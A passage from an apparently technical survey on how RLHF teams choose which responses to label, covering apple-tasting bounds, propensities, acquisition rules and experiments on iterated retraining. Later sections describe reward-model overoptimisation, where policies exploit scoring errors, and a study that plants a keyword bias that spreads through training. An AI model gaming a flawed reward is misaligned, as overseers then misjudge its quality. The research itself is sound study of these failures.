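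Raman and colleagues give another method that involves no chance, for problems like the single good variety. The learner counts the apples that a particular rule would have called good but that it threw away. When the count reaches √T, it tastes the next such apple. For 10,000 apples, the threshold is 100, and the learner makes at most 201 mistakes.

*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) then proved that a deterministic learner can succeed at any noise-free problem where a randomised one can. For T apples, the general bound on the deterministic learner's mistakes is about √(log T) times the randomised bound, or about three times for 10,000 apples. The gap is much larger when labels are noisy, as human preferences are. Still, a fixed schedule that sends every twentieth rejected candidate to annotators could expose a blind spot without randomness.

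Pre-ranking also gives a team more choice than the original problem allows, because the team has a whole batch of candidates and can decide which to label first. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner with this freedom. For some problems, the number of mistakes grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. When only one of many varieties is good, mistakes still grow roughly with the square root of the number of items, because the learner has to try each variety regardless of the order.

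### A soft ranking can end in a hard cut

Positivity means that every candidate of interest has a propensity, or chance of human review, above zero. A fixed schedule can fail this condition, because each candidate's place in the queue determines whether people see it, and still uncover an error. But a team that wants to reweight its labels to represent all candidates needs positivity and must know the propensities.

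Some pipelines appear to satisfy positivity because they turn scores into probabilities. The usual conversion gives candidate i the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

where r_i is its score and τ, the temperature, controls how evenly the formula spreads the weights. Every weight is above zero. Suppose that six long answers each score 2.0 and two concise ones each score 0.5. At a temperature of 1, each long answer has a weight of 15.5% and each concise one 3.5%.

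If the team then shows annotators the two answers with the largest weights, the concise answers still have a propensity of zero, because the conversion preserves the order of the scores. The concise answers are also never shown if the team drops every answer with a weight below 5%, or if it keeps the four highest-scoring answers and draws two of them at random. The weights become propensities only if the team uses them to draw the answers. Drawing two answers per prompt this way, without replacement, would give about 143 pairs of one long and one concise answer per 1,000 prompts, compared with none when the team shows the two answers with the largest weights.

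Drawing helps little at a low temperature. At τ = 0.25, the same scores would produce only about two mixed pairs per 1,000 prompts. Adding random noise to the scores before the cut can also restore positivity, but only if the noise can exceed the gap between scores. For example, noise between −0.5 and 0.5 cannot lift an answer past one that scores 1.5 points higher.

A simpler arrangement is to show the top two answers for 95% of prompts and a random pair for the other 5%. A random pair includes any given answer a quarter of the time, so an answer that never reaches the top two has a 1.25% chance of being shown, which is its propensity. Inverse propensity weighting would count each of its appearances 80 times. The weighted labels would represent these answers correctly on average, but estimates from a few labels would vary widely.

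### Exploring at random or where the model is unsure

Random exploration uses labels on types of response that the reward model already scores accurately. A team can avoid many of these labels by exploring where the model's predictions are uncertain. Grant and Leslie (2021) analyse one way to do this, Thompson sampling, in *Apple Tasting Revisited*. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the weights on an item's features. For each new item, it draws one set of weights from this distribution and acts as if they were correct.

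Suppose the estimated weight is −0.2 for both tables and exclamation marks. Few labels provide evidence about tables, so their estimate has a standard error of 0.5, while the one for exclamation marks has a standard error of 0.05. Thompson sampling draws a positive weight for tables about 34% of the time but for exclamation marks only about three times in 100,000. It therefore explores tables often and exclamation marks almost never.

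Grant and Leslie prove that the total extra loss, compared with knowing the correct weights, grows no faster than √(dT log T), where d is the number of features and T is the number of items. The bound is an average over the learner's prior distribution and assumes that a logistic formula like Bradley–Terry correctly describes the outcomes. In their simulations with five features and 500 items, a practical version of Thompson sampling accepted 90% of the items it should have, and 93% of its acceptances were correct. A method based on confidence bounds accepted every item it should have, but only 74% of its acceptances were correct, because its uncertainty estimates were so wide that it accepted nearly everything. With 20 features and 1,000 items, only 53% of that method's acceptances were correct.

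Another method chose at random for 10% of items. Its precision and recall were close to those of Thompson sampling, but its losses kept growing at a steady rate in both tests because it never explored less. Grant and Leslie suggest that lowering the share of random choices over time might help. In all of these simulations, the data came from the formula that the learners assumed, so the tests show how the methods handle uncertainty but not how they perform when that formula is wrong.

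A reward model's uncertainty is a poor guide to the errors it makes with confidence. In the concise-answer example, concise answers won only 30% of the 400 old comparisons because an earlier policy often left them incomplete. Those comparisons give concision a weight of −0.85, with a standard error of 0.11. The new policy writes good concise answers, which people prefer 70% of the time, so the correct weight is now +0.85. Thompson sampling would draw a weight above zero about four times in 10¹⁵ attempts, so in practice it would never choose a concise answer over a long one to test whether the penalty still holds.

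Random exploration doesn't depend on the model's confidence. If the team reviews a random pair for 5% of its 1,000 prompts, it gets about 21 mixed pairs per round. It would take 19 rounds to cancel the penalty by adding these pairs to the old data, but the team could detect the penalty much sooner by analysing them separately. After three rounds, it would have about 64 mixed pairs, and a 70% win rate for concise answers would be more than three standard errors above an even split.

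Large reward models add another difficulty because nobody can compute the exact distribution over their weights. Grant and Leslie had to approximate it even for their simple formula. They cite earlier work on basic bandit problems in which a small but persistent approximation error made losses grow in proportion to time. Their own approximation avoids the conditions for that failure, but nobody has proved the same for stand-ins such as disagreement between several reward models. If the models all learned from the same 400 comparisons, they would probably agree on the penalty.

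These weaknesses are a reason to keep some random exploration even when uncertainty guides most of it. Random exploration alone would be wasteful, but it can find mistakes that the model's uncertainty doesn't reveal.

### A guarantee for learning from comparisons

Apple tasting concerns labels for single items, whereas Xie and colleagues prove a guarantee for a policy that learns from comparisons of responses. In their method, the current policy generates one response to each prompt, the reference policy generates another, and an annotator picks the better one. Training makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. A bonus in the training objective also makes the reference policy's typical responses less probable, which shifts the current policy towards responses it has had less chance to generate.

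The guarantee concerns average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Leaving out logarithmic terms and factors for the range of the rewards, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best possible value grows in proportion to

$$\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce, and C measures how varied their responses are. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many comparisons. The bound does not include the exponential wait from the earlier worst case, where a weak penalty could delay discovery for more than 100,000 comparisons.

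The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula for some fixed reward with a limited range. The best policy must be among those that training could produce, and none of them may move too far from the reference policy. For C to be modest, as the proof also requires, one fixed mixture of responses must cover everything the policies might write, with no response more than C times as likely under any policy as in the mixture. Another factor in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. If one response is far better than another, people almost always choose it, so each comparison provides little information about the size of the gap.

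Annotators must also see the responses that the policies write. If a reward model filters those responses first, the comparisons no longer come from the distribution assumed in the proof. For example, the bonus could lead the policy to write more concise answers, and a top-two filter could withhold all of them from annotators.

### Where reward models differ from apples

A preference label depends on both responses in a pair, whereas tasting an apple reveals the quality of that apple alone. A team that selects individual hidden candidates therefore also needs a rule for choosing which response to compare each one with. If both answers are concise, the reward model's penalty for concision cancels out and the label can't expose it, so a team that draws a concise answer from the hidden set has to pair it with a long one, such as the answer that the reward model ranks first.

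Apple tasting counts tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one as equal mistakes. In a labelling project, a comparison that includes a poor response costs about as much as any other and can still be informative, whereas a good response in the hidden set does harm only if the reward model would have learned something from it. The rate that minimises mistakes over apples is therefore not necessarily the best way to divide an annotation budget. STAP also updates after each apple, while annotation vendors may deliver labels only once a week.

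Annotators also make errors, so results that assume noise-free labels don't apply. For noisy labels, Raman and colleagues bound the learner's regret, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule. If annotators share a preference for a confident tone, the best fixed rule by this measure also rewards that tone, so low regret would not mean that the reward model had become more accurate about quality.

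A changing policy is only partly a problem for the theory, because the worst-case bounds allow apples to arrive in any order. But the bounds count only mistakes on apples that arrive, and in RLHF the reward model influences which ones do, because it trains the policy. Suppose the reward model wrongly penalizes concise answers and the policy stops writing them. The bounds then count no further mistakes on concise answers, even though the reward model would still penalize them.

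Worst-case bounds are also too loose to set a budget. The bound for noisy labels depends on the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes on a worst-case sequence when it sees every label. With a dimension of 10 and 10,000 items, the formulas of Raman and colleagues put the lowest achievable regret between 112 and 2,879 mistakes. Nobody knows the dimension for a large neural reward model, so even a range that wide can't be computed for one. Real sequences may also be easier than the worst case. Sculley (2007), who studied problems such as spam filters whose users never open rejected mail, found that the standard apple-tasting conversion could request more labels than it needed for strong performance. Choosing which labels to request reduced the number.

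## Experiments on which responses to label

An acquisition rule determines which responses or pairs of responses a team sends for labelling. One rule selects the top two responses, and another draws pairs at random. Researchers have tested many more, usually to see which gives the best model for a fixed number of labels. A rule can do well on that measure and still leave out good responses that the reward model underrates, so it helps to check first which responses each rule can select.

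### The main rules applied to five answers

Several rules use the reward model's uncertainty as well as its scores. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same labels but have different random starting points. An answer's score is the average of the models' scores, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation. Suppose an ensemble gives these figures for five answers to the rice question. Each range extends one standard deviation on either side of the score.

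| Answer | Score | Uncertainty | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, accurate | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B: long, mostly accurate | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| C: long, drifts into recipes | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| D: concise, accurate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| E: concise, wrong number of days | −0.6 | 0.9 | −1.5 to 0.3 |

People would like D about as much as A. Every member of the ensemble learned to penalize concision, so the ensemble underrates D and has low uncertainty about it.

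A random draw can produce any of the ten possible pairs. D appears in four of them, and three of those pair it with a long answer, which is the comparison that can correct the penalty.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairing with eight other methods of choosing which responses to label. One of these methods pairs the best response with the worst. In the experiment, a judge rated every response to find these two, but a team with a limited budget would have to rely on the reward model's ranking.

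Double Thompson sampling comes from research on bandit problems, and Dwaracherla and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted it to reward models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). For each answer, it draws a random number from the range in the table, then selects the answer with the highest number. To select a second answer, it repeats the draw until a different answer has the highest number. Melikidze and colleagues used a version that eventually picks the second answer at random if the same answer keeps coming first. The figures below assume this happens after 30 redraws.

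MaxMinLCB also searches for two strong answers, but without the random draws. The first is the answer with the best worst-case chance of beating its rivals, and the second is the rival that could most plausibly beat the first.

InfoMax picks the pair with the largest joint uncertainty, which here is C and E. Given the ranges, C's chance of beating E could be anywhere from 48% to 96%, the widest spread of any pair.

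DeltaUCB picks the pair of answers with the largest optimistic gap, measured from the top of one answer's range to the bottom of the other's. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) also selects for contrast, using one random draw to pick the highest answer and a second to pick the lowest.

| Rule | Pair sent to annotators | Chance that they see D |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any of the ten | 40% |
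| Best against worst | A and E | 0% |
| Double Thompson sampling | A and B, about 95% of the time | 2% |
| MaxMinLCB | A and B | 0% |
| InfoMax | C and E | 0% |
| DeltaUCB | A and E | 0% |
| DRTS | A and E, about 86% of the time | 6% |

Pairing A with E can even support the penalty. People choose A because E gives the wrong number of days, but E is also shorter, so the label fits the ensemble's mistaken preference for longer answers.

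If E is not in the pool, D has the lowest score, so best against worst and DeltaUCB always pair it with A, and DRTS selects it about 97% of the time. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts, showing the top two never corrected a reward model that ranked both concise answers last. Pairing best with worst would produce 1,000 comparisons between a long and a concise answer in one round. If the concise answers won 70% of these, they would have won 59% of all such comparisons, including the 400 old ones, which is enough to reverse the penalty. Rules that select for contrast can correct an extreme error quickly and still miss a milder one, because a moderately underrated answer is in the middle of the ranking.

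Greater uncertainty about D would also help some rules. If the ensemble's members disagreed enough to give D an uncertainty of 1.8, D's range would run from −1.6 to 2.0. DeltaUCB would then pair D with A, because D's range would extend lower than any other response's. But InfoMax would pair D with E, another concise answer, so the label could not correct the penalty.

### Nine ways to build a dataset

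Melikidze and colleagues ran their comparison on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Thirty open-weight language models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered every prompt. The ensemble consisted of 20 small networks on top of an existing reward model, which stayed fixed. For each batch of 64 prompts, the ensemble scored the answers and the rule picked one pair per prompt. A judge then chose the winner of each pair, and the ensemble trained on all the labels collected so far before the next batch.

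A large language model, Qwen3 235B, judged the answers in place of people. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions, and the answer with the higher average won. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the judge agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time.

The team then trained a fresh reward model on each rule's dataset, starting from the same base model, and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The base model scored 0.290. The table shows each rule's gain over that score and the average gap between the judge's scores for the winner and loser. The researchers treat differences in gain below 0.02 as noise.

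| Rule | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Average gap between winner and loser |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | 0.96 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.224 | 0.27 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.230 | 0.18 |
| InfoMax | +0.297 | 0.51 |
| Best against worst, by the judge's scores | +0.318 | 3.32 |
| DRTS | +0.312 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | 2.59 |
| Same two models every time | +0.100 | 1.63 |

The two rules that pair likely winners, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, scored about 0.05 lower than random choice. They also scored lower on three other collections of prompts, although double Thompson sampling trailed by only 0.004 on one of them. Showing annotators the top two answers is a simpler version of the same idea, so these results are some evidence against showing the top two, even setting blind spots aside. DeltaUCB beat random choice on all four collections, by 0.023 to 0.061.

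The size of that lead is less certain. For each rule that uses the ensemble, the researchers chose among up to 12 combinations of settings based on results on RewardBench 2, the same benchmark they report. Random choice has no such settings. Repeated runs of DRTS varied with a standard deviation of 0.025, so if 12 settings were equally good, the best of 12 runs would beat the average by about 0.04 through luck, which is more than DRTS's lead of 0.034 over random choice. In a separate check with five random seeds, DRTS gained 0.277 on average and DeltaUCB 0.282, almost the same as the single figure for random choice. The researchers do not say which settings they used for this check, and settings chosen for another task might explain the lower figures. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB were tuned the same way and still lost to random choice, so luck is a less likely explanation for their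 results.

The team also used each dataset to train a policy by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Average performance on four benchmarks rose by 0.127 with DRTS, 0.046 with random pairs and 0.023 with double Thompson sampling. The gap between DRTS and random pairs was smaller under two related training methods, IPO and SimPO. DRTS gained 0.158 with IPO and 0.181 with SimPO, while random pairs gained 0.123 and 0.166.

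### Weak contrast or poor coverage

Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor results of double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB mainly to weak contrast between the two answers being compared. Under double Thompson sampling, even the losing answers averaged 4.58 out of 5. When both answers are that good, the label depends on small differences that the judge may get wrong, and the model learns little about what makes an answer bad.

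Poor coverage could produce the same result. Both rules selected responses mostly from large, recent models, so the fresh reward models were trained on few of the kinds of answer that the ensemble ranked low. A benchmark that tests whether a reward model recognizes wrong answers would expose that gap.

The contrast explanation fits the results for policies trained by DPO well. The three methods with the smallest gaps, MaxMinLCB, double Thompson sampling and InfoMax, gained no more than 0.023, while all the methods with gaps above 1.5 gained more than 0.1. For reward models, two results don't fit. InfoMax had about half the contrast of random pairs but did at least as well on RewardBench 2. Always comparing the same two Qwen 3 models, one small and one large, gave more contrast than random pairs but by far the smallest gain. The researchers attribute that small gain to a lack of diversity,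 and they take the strong result for random choice as a sign that reward models need diversity more than contrast.

When DRTS used only the 15 largest models, the gain from DPO fell from 0.112 to 0.017, but with the five largest and five smallest it was 0.090. Removing the small models reduces both contrast and coverage, so this test cannot separate their effects. A clearer test would keep the gap between winner and loser the same while varying how many kinds of answer the pairs include.

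Poor coverage is a condition for blind spots, but the experiment wasn't designed to find them. Each reported reward model started from the same base, and its score is an average over many kinds of question. A selection rule could raise that average without changing the ensemble's penalty on one type of answer. Labelers also see only two of the 30 answers to a prompt, whichever rule the team uses.

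The judge also limits which blind spots the experiment could reveal. Its instructions for honesty give 5 points to an answer that is correct and confident but 4 to one that is correct and uncertain. The team had also dropped a set of prompts that ask models to state their confidence, because the judge might give the resulting answers lower scores. If a reward model undervalued honest expressions of doubt, the judge's scores would partly share that bias.

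### Choosing pairs that are hard to call

Another reason to compare two similar answers is that the model can't yet tell which is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, select the pair with the most remaining uncertainty:

$$\text{remaining uncertainty}=D-|\hat g|$$

Here ĝ is the estimated gap between the two scores, and D is half the width of its confidence interval. The result is positive only when the interval includes zero, so either answer could be better. A pair with a wide interval can still rank low if the estimated gap is even larger.

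In a rough illustration using the rice example, D for each pair is the sum of the two answers' uncertainties. Answers B and C have a gap of 0.7 and a combined uncertainty of 1.1, so their remaining uncertainty is 0.4, the highest of any pair. Answers A and D have a gap of 1.8 and a combined uncertainty of 0.4, so their remaining uncertainty is −1.4, and only A and E rank lower. The rule would leave the comparison of A and D, which could correct the penalty, until almost last because the ensemble assigns low uncertainty to a gap that doesn't exist.

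Skipping pairs the reward model is confident about saves labels when that confidence is justified. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d independent kinds of pair. The preferred answer is obvious for all but one kind, where the gap between the two answers is a small number ε. A rule that reduces uncertainty evenly keeps labelling the obvious kinds and needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε². Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling a kind once its winner is clear and needs about d + 1/ε². With ten kinds and a gap of 0.1, that is 110 labels instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

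They also tested the rule on a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. A small, fixed language model converted each answer into numerical features, and the reward model learned only a weight for each feature. Over 50 runs with batches of 50 labels, reward models trained on pairs chosen by their rule predicted preferences on held-out pairs more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other rules. The held-out pairs came from a random split, so the test included kinds of pair that the rule had neglected. But each prompt came with only two answers, so the rule could choose only among pairs, not among several answers to the same prompt.

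In a simulation, the same researchers tested uncertainty sampling, a common rule that considers only how close the answers are and always labels the pair with the smallest estimated gap in quality. They created 100 pairs, 60 with a large gap and 40 with a small one. The 40 close pairs also differed along one shared direction, separate from the one that determined quality. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on those 40 pairs and collected little information about other directions. A winner could be named with confidence in a much smaller share of pairs than under random choice.

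This is direct evidence that an acquisition rule can cause poor coverage. But the neglected estimates were imprecise, not necessarily wrong. The simulated labels also followed the formula the model assumed, which removes one source of confident errors.

### Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested selection by uncertainty in a setting where they could see what it missed. Their reward model compares two answers directly. When its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system passes the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and more accurate language model. Otherwise, the system uses the reward model's judgment. For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

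The experiment used RM-Bench, a benchmark of 11,943 pairs of answers that tests whether reward models can recognise the better one despite differences in style. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts when the system passed 44% of pairs to the stronger judge.

| Pairs | Reward model alone | 44% passed on at random | 44% passed on by uncertainty | DeepSeek-R1 on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
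| Easy | 87.2 | 91.0 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Normal | 72.0 | 81.3 | 86.9 | 91.3 |
| Hard | 44.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 78.9 |

Choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty worked better than choosing them at random at every level of difficulty, with the largest gain on hard pairs. It captured 94% of the improvement that DeepSeek-R1 could provide on easy pairs, but 60% on hard pairs, where the reward model's style preferences did the most damage. The remaining 13.6 points on hard pairs come largely from pairs that the reward model misjudged with too little uncertainty for the system to pass them on.

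The uncertainty measure helps explain this because it depends on how far a pair lies from the training data. If the model learned to prefer a certain style from thousands of familiar answers, that preference would not raise the measured uncertainty.

Random choice did better than choosing by uncertainty in one category of another benchmark, the safety questions in RewardBench. With about 42% of all pairs going to the judge, accuracy on these questions was 91.6% with random choice, 90.0% with uncertainty, and 89.4% with the reward model alone. The difference between the two methods is small and comes from one comparison, but it is consistent with the reward model making some of its safety mistakes with confidence.

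The group also used the system to train a policy. With DeepSeek-R1 judging about 18% of pairs, the policy won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, compared with 28.5% when the pairs for DeepSeek-R1 were chosen at random. In both cases, the verdicts affected only the policy. Xu and colleagues suggest feeding them back to the reward model as a next step, but did not do so, so the experiment cannot show whether the reward model would have overcome its preferences about style.

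### The candidates matter as much as the rule

A team can also change which answers the policy writes before any rule chooses among them. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, do this with two altered versions of the current policy. They define a response's score as

$$r=\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{response})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{response})}$$

where π is the current policy, π_ref is the reference policy and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The score is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. One altered version multiplies each response's probability by e^r, which strengthens the effects of training. The other multiplies it by e^(−r), which partly reverses them. In the theoretical version of the method, roughly half of the pairs contain one response from each altered policy, and both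 responses in the remaining pairs come from the current policy.

Suppose the reference policy writes concise answers 25% of the time but training has reduced this to 1%. The second altered version writes them 1.4% of the time when β is 0.1 and 5.5% when β is 0.5. The method therefore partly restores answers that training has made rare, but only slightly when β is small. As with the method of Xie and colleagues, a reward-model filter could still keep these answers from annotators.

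Feng and colleagues report that collecting new preferences after each pass of training cut annotation and computing costs by more than 40% in tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An existing reward model took the place of the annotators and also scored the final policy. If the policy learned a mistaken preference from that reward model, the scoring would have counted it as an improvement.

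The source of the candidates may also explain why some studies find no benefit from active selection. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, used a rule that first picks the prompts where the policy is least certain what to write, then the pairs of responses with the largest estimated gap. They trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters by DPO on fresh responses, with reward models or language models as judges. Compared with choosing pairs at random, the rule did not consistently increase how often the judge preferred the trained policy, and each round took about 20 times as long.

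DeltaUCB and DRTS also look for contrast, yet they clearly beat random choice with DPO in the experiments of Melikidze and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that those experiments used candidate responses from 30 models, while Oh and colleagues compared responses from a single policy. Even the largest gap between two responses from the same policy may be small. Most developers who collect human preferences for a new model are closer to the single-policy case, unless they add responses from other models.

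Oh and colleagues did find one advantage of active selection when they trained a small Gemma model to be harmless. It avoided the collapses that occurred in some runs with random pairs, where average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 points with two of the judges. With the weakest judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by over 10 points, so a high win rate alone was a poor guide to quality.

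The benefit of active selection also depends on how uncertainty is estimated. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random selection using five estimation methods. Active selection was better with three of them, including an ensemble, but made no significant difference with the other two, one of which was the paper's own. A team that replaces random selection with an uncertainty-based rule would need to check that its estimate is good enough to justify the change.

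### Testing the rules with a planted bias

None of these experiments introduced a known bias into the model that ranks the candidates and then measured whether the bias survived under each rule. Benchmark scores and win rates combine many kinds of error, so a rule could improve both without correcting a particular bias.

The data from *ActiveUltraFeedback* would suit such a test because the judge scored all 30 answers to every prompt before selection began, about 1.8 million in total, including those that no rule selected. A researcher could first train the ensemble on a few hundred pairs in which the concise answer always loses, and then run each rule from there. To measure the bias after every few batches, the researcher would draw random pairs of long and concise answers and compare the ensemble's preferences with the judge's. These pairs would stay out of the training data.

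The rice example suggests that random pairs should reduce the penalty steadily, at a rate that depends on how many compare a long answer with a concise one. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB should leave the penalty largely in place if the long answers fill the top ranks. The effect of DeltaUCB and DRTS is harder to predict. If good concise answers fall to the bottom of the ranking, these rules should correct the penalty faster than random choice. If the answers at the bottom are concise but also wrong, each new label would appear to confirm the penalty.

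## Experiments on repeated rounds of labelling and retraining

A bias that survives one batch of labels may fade in later rounds, because each new policy produces different responses for people to compare. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, gives a similar reason for repeating the cycle. The first reward model is trained on the initial policy's responses, most of which deserve low scores. As the policy improves, it produces responses in a range where the reward model had few labels to train on and its scores are unreliable.

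Training on unreliable scores can lead to overoptimisation, in which scores keep rising while the responses' real quality stalls or falls. Fresh labels should limit this, because they cover the responses the policy now produces. There is much less evidence on whether they also correct the scores of good responses that the reward model underrates.

### Using a gold reward model in place of people

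Detecting overoptimisation requires knowing the real quality of responses throughout training, which would take far more labels than people can provide. Experimenters therefore replace the annotators with a gold reward model, a large model whose scores they treat as the truth, and use it to label a limited number of pairs of responses. They train a much smaller reward model on those labels, then train the policy on the smaller model's scores. They can then score any response with both reward models and see where the scores differ.

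Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used this method to follow four rounds of training. In each round, the gold model labelled 1,000 new pairs to train the small reward model. It also scored the policy's responses to 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 training steps, or 20 times a round. Over a full run, it scored about 160,000 responses but labelled only 4,000 pairs.

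A gold model can also score responses that a filter withheld or that the policy has stopped generating. With real annotators, a team would have to pay for those labels separately.

The disadvantage is that the gold model has its own biases. If it overrates confident answers, a small reward model that learns to do the same will appear accurate. Its labels are also consistent, whereas people disagree and get tired. The method measures how well one model learns another's preferences, which is probably easier than learning those of a group of people.

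### Four rounds of fresh labels

Wolf and colleagues used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward model 70 million and the gold model 7 billion. In each round, the policy from the previous round generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these labels and used its scores to train the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

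A team that repeats this cycle has to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds. The researchers compared several options, usually running each one with eight random seeds.

| What carries over | Options | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Latest round only; all rounds; an equal sample from each round | All rounds |
| Reward models | Latest only; mean or lowest score across all of them; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with the 70-million-parameter model |
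| Policy | Restart from the original; continue from the latest; start partway between the last round's first and final versions | Restart from the original |

They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is the average increase in the log probability of the policy's own responses. At 200 nats (units of natural logarithm), each token in a response of 256 tokens, the maximum length, is on average about 2.2 times as likely as it was at the start. The penalty for moving that far was only 0.02 points of reward, so it did little to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors.

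In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at similar distances for all three ways of combining labels, provided the policy restarted from the original each time. The gap between the trained reward model's score and the gold score also narrowed from round to round. Most methods improved little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained in the fourth, whatever the researchers carried over from earlier rounds.

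Keeping the labels from every round worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, this option had four times as many labels as the others, which may explain much of its lead. Sampling equally from every round, which kept the number of labels constant, did only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Older labels therefore seem to have helped mainly by increasing the total.

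Average scores also hid some of the disagreement. Wolf and colleagues put both models' scores on a common scale and compared the full distributions. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy's responses were very different from those in the labelled data.

Policies that didn't restart from the original often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after prolonged training. Starting between the original and latest policies worked better on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. A policy whose responses vary little also gives the labeller less to compare, so a team that continues from one may learn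 less from each new batch of labels.

### How responses reached the labeller

In this experiment, the policy generated two responses per instruction and the gold model compared them. No reward model filtered the responses, so each one was certain to be labelled (a propensity of 1). The study is good evidence that fresh labels on the current policy's output correct the scores of responses that the reward model overrates. It doesn't test what happens to responses withheld from labelling, because the team didn't withhold any.

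The reward model still influenced which responses got labels, because it had trained the policy that wrote them. An unfair penalty on concise answers could therefore persist once the policy stopped writing them. The narrowing gap between the two models wouldn't reveal this, because Wolf and colleagues measured it on responses that the policy wrote. If the policy wrote only long answers and the reward model scored those accurately, the gap would be zero, however wrong the scores for concise answers were.

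Restarting the policy doesn't solve this problem by itself. The policy may write concise answers again at the start of each round, but the labelled responses come from the end of the previous round, after 6,000 steps of training. Keeping old labels helps more, because the first batch came from the original policy and contains whatever variety that policy had.

Wolf and colleagues also discuss performative stability, a condition in which training a policy on a reward model and then retraining the reward model on that policy's responses gives the same reward model again. A stable reward model would not be overoptimised, because it would fit the responses it leads the policy to write. It could still have a blind spot, since its errors on responses the policy doesn't write would not affect retraining. The researchers add that repeated rounds may not reach stability quickly, because a small change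 in the reward model can produce a very different policy.

### When new responses share the same bias

Fresh labels may also fail to correct an overrated feature if every new response has it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) followed a planted bias over five rounds. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model so that about half of its responses to prompts containing "can you" were helpful and repeatedly mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a labelled pair.

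When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs of responses with similar content, it chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in the policy's own responses, the keyword was correlated with higher quality, so the reward model learned to reward it. After the policy was trained on that reward model, the share of its responses with the keyword rose from 19.4% to nearly 100%.

For each later round, the researchers collected rankings of the best policy's responses to 2,560 new prompts and added the resulting pairs to the old ones. They trained a new reward model on all the pairs and restarted policy training from the original policy. As in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, no reward model filtered the responses before the judge ranked them. The table shows how the labelled data changed.

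| Round | Labelled pairs | Keyword in both responses | Keyword only in the winner | Keyword only in the loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,120 | 3.12% | 41.21% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 7,680 | 34.38% | 28.52% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 10,240 | 49.69% | 22.48% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 59.41% | 18.32% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 15,360 | 64.52% | 16.88% | 0.04% |

The keyword spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth round and much more slowly in the fifth. Response quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, so the correction reduced some of the benefit of training.

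The judge hardly ever chose a response without the keyword over one with it, even in the later rounds. Multiplying the percentages by the number of pairs shows that only six to eight pairs had the keyword in just the losing response throughout, while the number with it in just the winning response grew from about 2,110 to 2,590. About 97% of the pairs added for the second round had the keyword in both responses, so they couldn't be used to tell whether the judge favoured it.

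Hahm and colleagues attribute the eventual improvement to the falling share of pairs in which only the winner had the keyword. Comparing two responses that both mention "AI" may also train the reward model to recognise quality in other ways and rely less on the word. Or responses that repeated the word less often may have tended to win. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Labelling matched pairs with and without the keyword would be a more direct remedy, since the judge mostly preferred the version without it. However, training gave the policy no incentive to produce such pairs.

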